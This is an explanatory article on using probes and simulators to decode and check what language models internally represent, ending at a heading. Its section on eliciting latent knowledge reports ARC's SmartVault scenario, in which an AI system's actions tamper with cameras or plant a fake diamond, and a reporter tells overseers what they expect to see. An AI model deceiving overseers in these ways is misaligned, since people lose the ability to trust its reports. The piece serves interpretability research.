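# Partially simulable domains as tests of methods for decoding AI beliefs

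## What it means to decode a model's beliefs, and where the answers can be computed

Decoding a language model's beliefs means using the numbers inside the network to work out what it represents as true. Researchers mostly do this with probes, small models that they train to predict a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. The quantity might be the colour of a disc on a game board, or the value of a variable halfway through a computer program. Researchers look inside the network because its outputs are weak evidence of what it believes. Developers can train a model to assert something, so, as Sutradhar and Roger note in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), behaviour alone cannot prove that the model believes it.

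Beliefs decoded from a model's internals also need checking. This is easy in a board game, because a short program can compute the true position after any sequence of moves. Nobody has such a program for most questions about the world. Program execution, physics and chemistry lie in between. Computers can calculate some answers in these domains exactly and others approximately, and some answers come only from measurement. This mix makes the domains useful for testing probes.

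### Hidden states, probes and scores

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list at the last token, after the last layer, determines the model's prediction of what comes next. A hidden state is the list, or vector, at one layer and one token position. It has 512 numbers in the small game-playing network described below and several thousand in large models.

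A probe receives only a hidden state, not the text that produced it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. To build a probe, a researcher runs many inputs through a frozen model (one whose weights don't change) and pairs each hidden state with the right answer. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these pairs and scores it on the rest.

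A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the hidden state *x*. If a square on a board can be empty, black or white, the probe computes softmax(*Wx*), where *W* holds three sets of fitted weights, one for each possible answer, and softmax turns the three sums into probabilities. A common nonlinear probe computes softmax(*W*₁ReLU(*W*₂*x*)). It takes weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and takes weighted sums of the results before applying softmax. The extra step lets the probe recover quantities that no weighted sum captures, but it also gives the probe more capacity to compute the answer itself. Careful studies therefore include a control baseline, which shows how well a probe would do if the model did not represent the quantity.

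Five scores recur in this research, including accuracy and AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of cases that the probe gets right, and it means little unless compared with the accuracy of a trivial guess. On an Othello board, for example, calling every square empty is right about 53% of the time. AUROC suits yes-or-no questions. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), which tests a detector of illegal game moves, explains AUROC as the probability that the detector gives a randomly picked violation a higher score than a randomly picked legal move. The paper's detector reached about 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect.

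The other three scores apply to numerical quantities. R² equals one minus the ratio of the probe's squared errors to the squared errors of always guessing the average true value. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line, however steep the line is. Percentage error is the size of the error as a percentage of the true value. The three scores can disagree sharply. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and a probe returns 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1, every prediction is off by 100%, and R² is −6.

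### The board-game starting point

Much of this work began with Othello, a game on an 8×8 board in which placing a disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of the same colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Memory of past games does not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training set every game that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves.

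Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict the contents of each square, using a program that replays the moves to determine the correct board. Linear probes never got below a 20% error rate. Nonlinear probes reached 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

The linear probe had failed because of how the discs were labelled. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced the labels black and white with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, and a linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong terms, which is more likely in domains where nobody knows the natural ones. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*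 (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later extended the basic finding to seven language models.

High accuracy shows that a quantity is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from hidden states better than suitable baselines can. Showing that the model uses the quantity, so that its later computation depends on it, requires an intervention. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the idea with a crow that calls out Othello moves. If someone rearranges the position while the crow is away, and its next call is legal only in the new arrangement, the crow must be keeping track of the board and basing its calls on it. Nanda and colleagues did the equivalent by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden states to flip one disc in the represented board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.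 The predictions contained 2.7 errors on average without the edit and 0.10 with it.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and found that in most of them the board states read out by probes had no causal role in predicting the next move. A probe can decode the board correctly from a representation that the model doesn't use to choose its moves.

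### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

In a game, the researcher knows the true position. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a harder case, in which a model has information that its overseers lack. Its example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then carries out actions whose forecast footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might look good only because they tamper with the camera or leave a fake diamond on the pedestal. A predictor that forecasts the misleading footage correctly must somehow represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge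 is the problem of getting such facts out of the predictor.

An obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer and hope it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues object that two very different reporters would pass this training.

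The direct translator converts the predictor's own representation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what sits at every point in space, while people think in categories like "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag", the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and gives the matching category. The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor represents and works out what a person watching the forecast footage would conclude. Both give the same answers on every training question, because people got those questions right. When tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that nothing is wrong. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces them. ARC summed up the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

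A probe is a very simple reporter and has a similar problem. Herrmann and Levinstein note that researchers can test truth probes only on settled, unambiguous facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. A probe may be detecting any of these properties instead of truth. For example, in their earlier work, probes that scored above 80% on common facts dropped to between 40% and 60% once the dataset included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

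A program can compute any number of facts that no one has written down, such as the position after 30 random moves, so truth no longer coincides with common opinion. A researcher can also pick cases that a person working by eye would get wrong. On those cases the direct translator and the human simulator should disagree, and the program shows which is right.

### The correct answer and the model's belief

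A computed label is the correct answer according to a simulator or calculator. It can differ from a model's belief, which is what the model represents as true and acts on, because models are often wrong. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, on thousands of synthetic documents built around a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Models trained this way generally applied the false claim in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended it in argument. The researchers also fitted probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted claims. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the probes mostly marked the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. Such a probe fails when scored against the correct answers, even though it seems roughly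 right about what the model had come to believe.

In arithmetic, it can be hard to say which answer a model believes. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave three-digit sums to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and read its hidden states at the equals sign, just before the answer. They balanced the sums so that the model got about half of them wrong. Probes for the first digit of the model's own answer reached about 92% accuracy. Probes for the first digit of the correct answer also exceeded 90%, although a probe that only copied the model's answer would have scored about 50%.

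Sun and colleagues think the second set of probes did not simply do the addition, because the two numbers were readable at an early layer while their correct sum became readable only in much deeper ones. They suggest that the hidden state holds partial, noisy information about the right result, which the probe refines and the model's output step fails to decode fully. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a probe recovered the correct value with 73.9% accuracy on trials that the model had answered wrongly, against about 2% for chance. It seems a stretch to call such information a belief when the model's answer did not follow it.

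The case that a model believes the right answer is stronger when it gives that answer under other conditions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to judge statements correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, models given Bob prompts accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The best linear probes, fitted only on Alice prompts, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts when applied to Bob prompts, and 75% when the Bob questions were also harder than those used for fitting. The models evidently kept a representation of the right answer while writing the wrong one.

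Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like. It should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across logically related sentences, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. Researchers can check accuracy directly with a simulator, but they need separate experiments for the other three.

### Between games and the open world

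In a partially simulable domain, programs can compute some consequences exactly, while others can only be approximated or measured. Program execution, physics and chemistry are all partially simulable. Othello is fully simulable, because a program can compute the state of every square after every move. At the other extreme are unsimulable questions, which no available program can answer. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include whether string theory is the correct framework for quantum gravity and whether climate change will cause a global recession by 2050.

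| Domain | Computed exactly | Approximated | No program gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program execution | The value of every variable after each step | The sign of a result, worked out from signs alone | Whether any given program will eventually stop |
| Physics | The path of one planet around one star under Newton's laws | The drag on a car in turbulent air | The strength of gravity itself, which physicists measure |
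| Chemistry | The number of rings in a molecule, from its structural formula | The energy of a large molecule | Whether a new compound will harm the human liver |

Programs offer the cleanest exact answers. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, run a program on an input and record its full state after every step. This record is called a trace, and each state in it can serve as a label for a probe.

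Jin and Rinard describe abstract interpretation, which replaces exact program states with coarser descriptions that are still guaranteed to be correct. For example, knowing only the signs of a negative and a positive number is enough to determine the sign of their product, but not of their sum. Approximations in physics and chemistry usually have no such guarantee. A simulation of air flow divides space into cells and uses simplified formulas for eddies smaller than a cell, so its estimate of drag may be wrong by an uncertain amount. When a probe's output differs from that estimate, the error could be in the probe, the model or the simulator.

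The last column includes both provable and practical limits. Work going back to Alan Turing in 1936 proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. The physics and chemistry entries are uncomputable only in practice, with current theory and software. Experiments can still measure these quantities, though often slowly and with errors of their own, so a researcher can fit a probe on quantities from the first column and later compare its readings with laboratory results. For open-world questions, such a check is often unavailable or comes only after the answer has stopped being useful.

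## How a simulator supplies the answers for a probe, and how its errors limit the test

In a computable domain, a simulator can supply millions of correct values for training and testing a probe. But mistakes in pairing or splitting the data can inflate the probe's score, and mistakes in the simulator can raise or lower it.

### From inputs to a score

The researcher first generates inputs, varying anything that might give the answer away. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) generated 24,300 short Python programs to study how language models work out their results. In the programs with loops, they varied the starting values and the number of repetitions and randomised the variable names, so a probe could not link a particular name to a particular answer. Too little variety can make a probe's score meaningless. Jin and Rinard, whose small model writes programs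 for a simulated robot, got some high probe scores early in training because the probe had very little to learn. At one point, the model was writing the same nine-instruction program whatever the input.

The researcher then runs the simulator on each input, records the quantity of interest, and matches each recorded value to a layer and a token position. The right match depends on the domain:

- Chen and colleagues executed each program and paired its result with the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, where the model has access to the whole program. They fitted a separate probe for every layer.
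- Jin and Rinard took the hidden state from which the model produces an instruction and paired it with the robot's situation after carrying out that instruction.
- Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, tested networks that forecast physical simulations one step ahead. They paired the hidden state at time *t* with the simulated quantity at time *t* + 1.
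- Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, averaged the hidden states over all tokens, since a property such as molecular weight belongs to the whole molecule.
- Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, studied AI agents that repair real software over dozens of steps. They parsed the code and ran its tests after every edit, and each token that the agent wrote before its next edit inherited the result.

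If the matching is off by one step, the probe tests whether the model anticipates the future instead of whether it tracks the present. The score may barely change, because neighbouring states are often alike. In Jin and Rinard's data, guessing that the robot's next situation will be the same as its current one scores 83.9%.

The next step is to split the pairs into a training set and a test set. Splitting them at random is usually wrong. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, point out that hidden states from one chain of written reasoning are strongly correlated. They therefore divided questions, not states, into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four. The problem is worse for Silva and colleagues, whose 22.4 million hidden states come from only 1,231 tasks, with up to ten attempts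 at each. Each label covers about a thousand tokens of the agent's output on average. With a random split, almost every test state would closely resemble a training state with the same label, and a probe could score well by recognising the task alone. Silva and colleagues put all attempts at a task in the same set.

In chemistry, the equivalent is to hold out whole families of molecules, such as all those that share a core ring structure (a scaffold). Even this test can be too easy. When Balaji and colleagues' language models predicted molecules with held-out scaffolds, their loss was only about 2% worse than on a random sample, but on the molecules least like the training data, the smallest model's loss was 2.4 times as high. Internò and colleagues tested their probes on simulations with settings outside the training range, such as new cooling rates for a gas.

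Fitting the probe is the simplest step, though it involves some choices. Chen and colleagues restricted answers to single digits but gave the probe an eleventh option, "none of these", which they trained on programs with longer answers. Without it, the probe would have to choose a digit even at layers that hold no information about the answer, and would sometimes be right by luck. The model must also stay frozen, because fine-tuning it while fitting the probe can create or destroy the representation under study. A researcher who wants to report the best layer should choose it using a separate validation set, because the highest of many test scores is partly luck.

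The last step is to score the probe on the held-out cases, with a measure that suits the labels. On one of Silva and colleagues' two benchmarks, more than 92% of the labels for whether the code parses were positive. A probe that always answered yes would have an accuracy above 92% but an AUROC of only 0.5.

### Control baselines

A high score on held-out cases isn't enough to show that the model represents the quantity. Hewitt and Liang (2019) observe in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a hidden state preserves the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Researchers therefore use several baselines, each of which rules out a different explanation for the score.

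The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. When Silva and colleagues did this, AUROC fell to 0.50. A higher figure would have pointed to a fault in the scoring. Silva and colleagues also conclude that the original signal was in the representation and not an artefact of the probe's capacity. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because shuffling breaks every link between input and label, so a probe that had computed the answer itself from the text would also have dropped to 0.50.

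Hewitt and Liang's control tasks test for memorisation. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one nonlinear layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so the extra capacity greatly increased memorisation but barely improved accuracy on the real task.

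Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks most informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look little like language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible model just memorises the labels. Jin and Rinard note that random labels also destroy a program's structure, so they cannot show whether the hidden state only stores a list of instructions that the probe has learned to execute. They instead kept the programs and changed what the instructions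 mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That seems too generous when the probe could compute the answer itself, because selectivity measures only how much the probe can memorise.

Another baseline is a probe on the raw input. If it does as well as a probe on the hidden states, the model has not made the quantity any easier to read. In Internò and colleagues' test on planetary orbits, a linear probe for force reached a correlation of 0.45 from the raw input and 0.91 from the hidden states. The improvement could come from knowledge of physics or only from some useful nonlinear mixing of the inputs. A nonlinear probe on the raw input would be a stronger test.

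When the input is text, it may contain the answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed six models that follow a variable through a Python program. A random guess among *K* candidate values in the text is right one time in *K*. When the models gave the wrong value, probes found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as such guessing would. The study also checked that the probes were not simply picking the most recent value.

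Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, dealt with a similar shortcut in chemistry. Their model takes molecules written as strings of symbols. Longer strings tend to describe larger molecules, so a probe could estimate many properties from length alone. The researchers predicted each property from the string's length and three other simple statistics, subtracted that prediction, and probed for what remained. This test is strict because it also discards any real information about molecular size that the model encodes.

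A probe on an untrained network, like the random-weight version of Othello-GPT, shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the network's architecture. Random layers scramble the input but keep much of its information, which can make some nonlinear quantities easier for a linear probe to recover. Only the improvement over this baseline reflects what the model learned, and Balaji and colleagues tracked their probes' improvement over it during training.

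Researchers can also limit the probe's capacity. Hewitt and Liang cut the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. Its accuracy on the real task fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%, while its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Penalising large weights also helped with the right setting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular method at the time but did not help consistently. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids having to pick a probe size. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe, so a large probe gains no advantage by memorising the labels.

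### What wrong labels do to the score

All of these baselines take the labels to be correct. Suppose instead that a quantity has two possible values, that the probe is right with probability *a*, and that the simulator's label is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the probe. The probe matches the label when both are right, with probability *a*(1 − *e*), or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)*e*. The measured agreement *m* is therefore

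*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a probe that is right 95% of the time scores 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.86 against them, and a perfect probe scores only 0.90.

If the researcher knows *e*, rearranging the formula recovers the true accuracy: *a* = (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). Medical researchers use corrections of this kind when they have to judge a new test against an imperfect older one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* names three of them, all of which require known error rates and independent errors. Even with the correction, noisy labels require more data. In the example above, it takes about four noisily labelled cases to estimate *a* as precisely as one perfectly labelled case would. Lam and Stork (2003) calculated this ratio for classifiers in general in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of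 Test Data with Noisy Labels* and found that it can be surprisingly low.

Errors in numerical labels similarly limit a probe's measured score. If the labels contain random error whose variance is a tenth of the variance of the true values, a perfect probe reaches an R² of 1 − 0.1/1.1, or about 0.91.

Random errors do less harm in the training set than in the test set, because they partly cancel out in training. Cormack and Kołcz report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from users' feedback have higher error rates than the best spam filters, including filters trained on those same labels. A probe can likewise become more accurate than the labels it learned from, but a test against equally noisy labels would not show this.

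Errors that the model shares with the simulator have the opposite effect. If a simulator is wrong in 10% of cases and a model has learned its output perfectly, mistakes included, a probe that reads the model faithfully will agree with the simulator every time but be right only 90% of the time. The correction formula gives (1 − 0.10)/0.80, or 112.5%, an impossible accuracy which shows that the errors were not independent. If the model shares only some of the simulator's errors, the corrected accuracy may look normal.

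Let *b* be the share of cases in which probe and label are both wrong. For two-valued labels, agreement is then *a* − *e* + 2*b*, where *a* is the probe's accuracy and *e* is the share of labels that are wrong. If the probe is right 90% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong, agreement can range from 80%, if the two are never wrong on the same case, to 100%, if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. Independent errors would give 82%. Conversely, if a researcher observes 86% agreement and knows that 10% of the labels are wrong, the probe's true accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96%. Lam and Stork also derive upper and lower bounds for errors that are not independent.

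*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a test that detects 80% of infections appears to detect 96% when the comparison test misses half of all infections and the two tend to miss the same ones.

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* warns that independence is especially doubtful when a classifier and its reference rest on the same process. This is common in simulated domains. Internò and colleagues' fluid models learned from the same kind of simulation that supplied the labels, so a successful probe is evidence that the model represents the simulated star. How well it represents a real star depends on how accurate the simulation is. Similarly, a language model trained on chemistry papers may have read values calculated with the same formula a researcher later uses for labels.

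Here the simulator supplies the labels, as fallible humans did in ARC's SmartVault example, and a probe that reproduces the simulator's mistakes corresponds to ARC's "human simulator". To distinguish such a probe from one that reports the AI's beliefs, the researcher needs cases where the simulator is known to be wrong, perhaps from a laboratory measurement or a more detailed simulation, and can then check which answer the probe gives.

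How much a simulator's errors matter depends on the claim being tested. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for dental disease in X-rays, argues that experts' annotations of the same X-rays are an adequate reference for software that claims to find dark areas, but not for software that claims to detect the disease. Similarly, a formula's output is a good label for testing the claim that a model represents that output.

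### Sources of labels, from exact to empirical

| Source | Example of a label | How the label can be wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | The value of a variable after one line of Python | Almost only through a mix-up, such as recording the wrong step | Run the program again |
| Static analysis | The sign of a variable, whatever the input | Never, if the method is sound, but it may return "unknown" | Run the program on sample inputs |
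| Numerical solver | The position of a planet pulled by two stars | Finite steps, rounding, and physics missing from the equations | Repeat with smaller steps, then compare with observations |
| Empirical formula | How strongly a molecule prefers an oily solvent to water | Poor fit, especially for molecules unlike those behind the formula | Measure it in a laboratory |

An interpreter, the software that executes a program, gives exact answers about what happened when the program ran, but the concept a probe is meant to detect may be broader. For example, Silva and colleagues label a program fully correct if it passes the benchmark's tests, even if it has a bug that no test covers. A probe trained on this label learns to predict test results.

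Static analysis, such as abstract interpretation, derives facts about a program without running it. Its main weakness as a source of labels is that it sometimes returns "unknown". If the researcher drops those cases, the test covers only programs that are easy to analyse. If "unknown" becomes a label of its own, the probe may learn to predict where the analysis fails rather than a fact about the program.

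A numerical solver advances a system in small steps, and each step introduces some error. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and decays at a rate equal to its current size has an exact value of 0.368 after one unit of time. Euler's method, the simplest solver, gives 0.349 with ten steps (5.2% too low) and 0.358 with twenty (2.6% too low). Halving the step size roughly halves the error, so the difference between the two results is a good estimate of the second result's error, even when nobody knows the exact answer.

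These errors are systematic. With ten steps, the label is 5.2% too low for every starting value, and a linear probe can fit these labels with an R² of 1 while returning values that are all too low by the same percentage. Smaller steps fix that problem, but they don't correct errors caused by a force missing from the equations.

The error in an empirical formula can't be reduced by using a smaller step size. Elabid and colleagues computed their labels with RDKit, a free chemistry program, and those labels differ widely in exactness. The number of heavy atoms in a molecule is a simple count, but RDKit estimates logP, a measure of how much the molecule prefers an oily solvent to water, from the molecule's structure. Balaji and colleagues also used docking scores, which are a program's estimates of how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. Averaging a probe's scores over all these labels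 would mix exact facts with rough estimates, so the scores are easier to interpret when researchers report each kind of label separately.

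## Recovering the state of a simple robot program from a language model

Labels from an interpreter are almost always right, but it can still be unclear whether a probe found a program's state in the model or computed the state itself. Jin and Rinard (2023) faced this problem when they trained a language model to write instructions for a simulated robot and used probes to read the robot's situation from the model's hidden states. They believe their paper, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, was the first attempt to decode program states from a language model. Their 2024 paper repeated the experiment with a harder design, which ruled out some simpler explanations.

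### The robot and the training text

The robot comes from Karel, a teaching language developed at Stanford in the 1970s. It moves around an 8×8 grid in which some squares hold obstacles or markers. Jin and Rinard used five instructions. The "move" instruction takes the robot one square forward, or does nothing if an obstacle is in the way. The "turnLeft" and "turnRight" instructions rotate it by 90 degrees, and "putMarker" and "pickMarker" add or remove a marker on its square. Jin and Rinard left out Karel's loops and conditionals, so a program is a list of instructions, and each instruction adds one state to the trace.

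The training data came from 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions, each run on five random grids. The text for each program showed the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the instructions. A network with 350 million parameters, starting from random weights, learned to predict this text one token at a time. The text never included the intermediate grids, so the model could learn what an instruction does only from the combined effect of six or more instructions.

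For the test, the model received 10,000 new sets of starting and final grids and wrote a program for each set. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into their final grids, even if it differed from the program that had produced them. By the end of training, 92.4% of the model's programs were correct.

### What the probes recovered

As the model wrote each program, an interpreter executed the instructions written so far on the five starting grids. Jin and Rinard kept three features of each resulting state: the robot's direction, its position relative to where it started, and whether an obstacle was directly ahead. They call this an abstract state because it leaves out the markers and most of the map. Tracking these features through a program is a form of abstract interpretation, as is tracking the signs of numbers instead of their values. The direction depends only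 on the starting direction and the instructions. The other two also depend on where the obstacles are, so a model must use information from the grid to track them.

The researchers averaged the model's hidden states over all its layers, which gave 1,024 numbers for each instruction. They then trained a linear probe and two nonlinear ones, with one and two hidden layers. The geometric mean of the accuracies on the three features was 63.2% for the linear probe, 79.1% for the probe with one hidden layer and 82.3% for the probe with two.

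The 82.3% score is for individual features, not the whole abstract state. If errors on the three features were independent, the probe would get all three right in only about 56% of cases. Accuracy also differed a lot between features. After six instructions, the two-layer probe was right about direction 87.6% of the time, position 73.6% and obstacles 80.5%, compared with 59.9%, 60.9% and 74.6% for the linear probe.

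The robot's direction gives the clearest evidence that the hidden states contain more than the starting grid. Three of the five possible instructions leave the direction unchanged, but after six random instructions the robot faces its original direction only about 27% of the time. Even the linear probe did much better than that. The obstacle scores are harder to interpret. They stayed between about 73% and 80% for every probe and program length, and Jin and Rinard don't report how often a probe would be right if it always gave the more common answer.

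The probes' labels describe what the model's program does, even when the program is incorrect. In these cases, the model's belief about the robot is most likely to differ from the label. The published scores combine correct and incorrect programs, so they don't show whether a probe tracks the belief or the label when the two differ.

### How the scores changed during training

Jin and Rinard divide training into three phases, which they call babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition. During babbling, the first half of training, the model wrote highly repetitive programs, and about 10% were correct. During syntax acquisition, the next quarter, its programs became much more varied, but the share of correct ones rose only to 25%. During semantics acquisition, the last quarter, variety stayed about the same while the share of correct programs rose above 90%.

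All three probes' scores reached a minimum in the middle phase and then rose with the share of correct programs. Over the second half of training, a straight-line fit between probe score and program correctness had an R² of 0.904 for the linear probe, 0.886 with one hidden layer and 0.821 with two. This correlation would be expected if the model writes better programs because it tracks the robot better. But each fit uses only about ten snapshots of a single training run, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will be strongly correlated.

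A model might also score well by recalling states from its training text. In the 2023 version, the training programs had between one and eight instructions, so the text included grids after one or two steps. The 2024 training programs all had at least six instructions, so the text never included the states after each of the first five steps. The probes still worked on those early states. For example, the two-layer probe identified direction correctly 87% to 89% of the time at each of the first five steps.

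Jin and Rinard found signs that the model was recalling training examples. The linear probe's accuracy on direction rose from 51.5% at the fifth step to 59.9% at the sixth, the first step at which the training text contained similar examples. The two-layer probe's accuracy on position fell almost steadily as programs got longer, from 93.3% after one instruction to 62.9% after eight. They see this decline as a sign that the model executes programs step by step and accumulates mistakes. However, position also becomes harder to guess as a program gets longer. After one random instruction, the robot is still on its starting square at least 80% of the time, while after eight it could be on any of dozens of squares.

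### States the program has not reached yet

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's state one and two instructions further ahead. They compared the probes' scores with those of a baseline that receives the true current state and assumes it will not change.

| | Current state | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
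| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Assume no change | 100% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

One step ahead, every probe did worse than the baseline. Two steps ahead, only the two-layer probe beat it, by 1.7 points. But the baseline has a large advantage because it uses the true current state, which no probe receives. A fairer comparison is with a probe that decodes the current state with 82.3% accuracy and predicts that it will stay the same. If the combined score is treated as a single accuracy, such a probe would score roughly 62% to 67% two steps ahead, well below the two-layer probe's 77.3%. The hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about where the robot is going.

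Jin and Rinard suggest that the model encodes what it intends to write. However, the text includes the final grids, and near the end of a program, the state two steps ahead is often the final state. A probe could therefore find that state in the model's representation of the text even if the model had no plan.

A further experiment partly separates tracking from anticipation. Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and had the model process the original random program instead of writing its own. The two-layer probe's score for the state two steps ahead fell from 77.3% to 53.9%, as expected, since nothing in the text now indicated which instructions would come next. Its score for the state one step in the past fell only from 85.6% to 82.5%, so information about the instructions already processed was still there even without the final grids.

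### Changing what the instructions mean

These scores don't show whether the model or the probe worked out the robot's state. The hidden states might store only the starting grids and the list of instructions, and the probe might have learned to execute the list. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin compares the probe to a forensic analyst who searches a pile of data for the robot's movements. The pile might contain only the instructions, and the analyst might have learned to follow them.

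To test it, they kept the programs and the hidden states but changed what the instructions mean. In the "flip" version, turnLeft and turnRight swap meanings. They reran every program through an interpreter under the new meanings, then trained a new probe to predict the resulting states from the original hidden states. The table traces one program under both sets of meanings for a robot that starts facing north with no obstacles nearby.

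| Instruction | State under the original meanings | State under the flipped meanings |
|---|---|---|
| turnRight | Facing east, on the starting square | Facing west, on the starting square |
| move | Facing east, one square east | Facing west, one square west |
| turnLeft | Facing north, one square east | Facing north, one square west |
| move | Facing north, one square east and one north | Facing north, one square west and one north |

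If the hidden states hold only a list of instructions, the new probe should do as well as the old one, because executing "turnRight" as a left turn is no harder than executing it as a right turn. If the hidden states hold the robot's original state, the new probe should do worse, because it has to convert east into west.

The conversion is easy in this example because the flipped path is a mirror image of the original. An obstacle can break this symmetry. If there were one immediately west of the start, the first flipped "move" would fail, and the robot would finish one square north of the start instead of one west and one north. A probe would then need the obstacle's location to convert the original path to the flipped one.

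Jin and Rinard also tried an "adversarial" version, which changes the meaning of every instruction. PickMarker becomes a right turn, putMarker a left turn, turnRight a move, turnLeft a right turn and move a left turn. These are the combined scores for the current state, with the drop from the original score in brackets:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% (5.9 points) | 53.1% (10.1 points) |
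| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% (2.3 points) | 66.7% (12.4 points) |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% (1.7 points) | 76.1% (6.2 points) |

Every score fell, and Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis. The flip version also helped explain the misleadingly high scores from the babbling phase. When the model was writing only a few programs, probes learned the flipped states just as easily as the original ones. The difference between the two scores was therefore close to zero, and it became clearly positive only later in training.

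### Why the drops are hard to interpret

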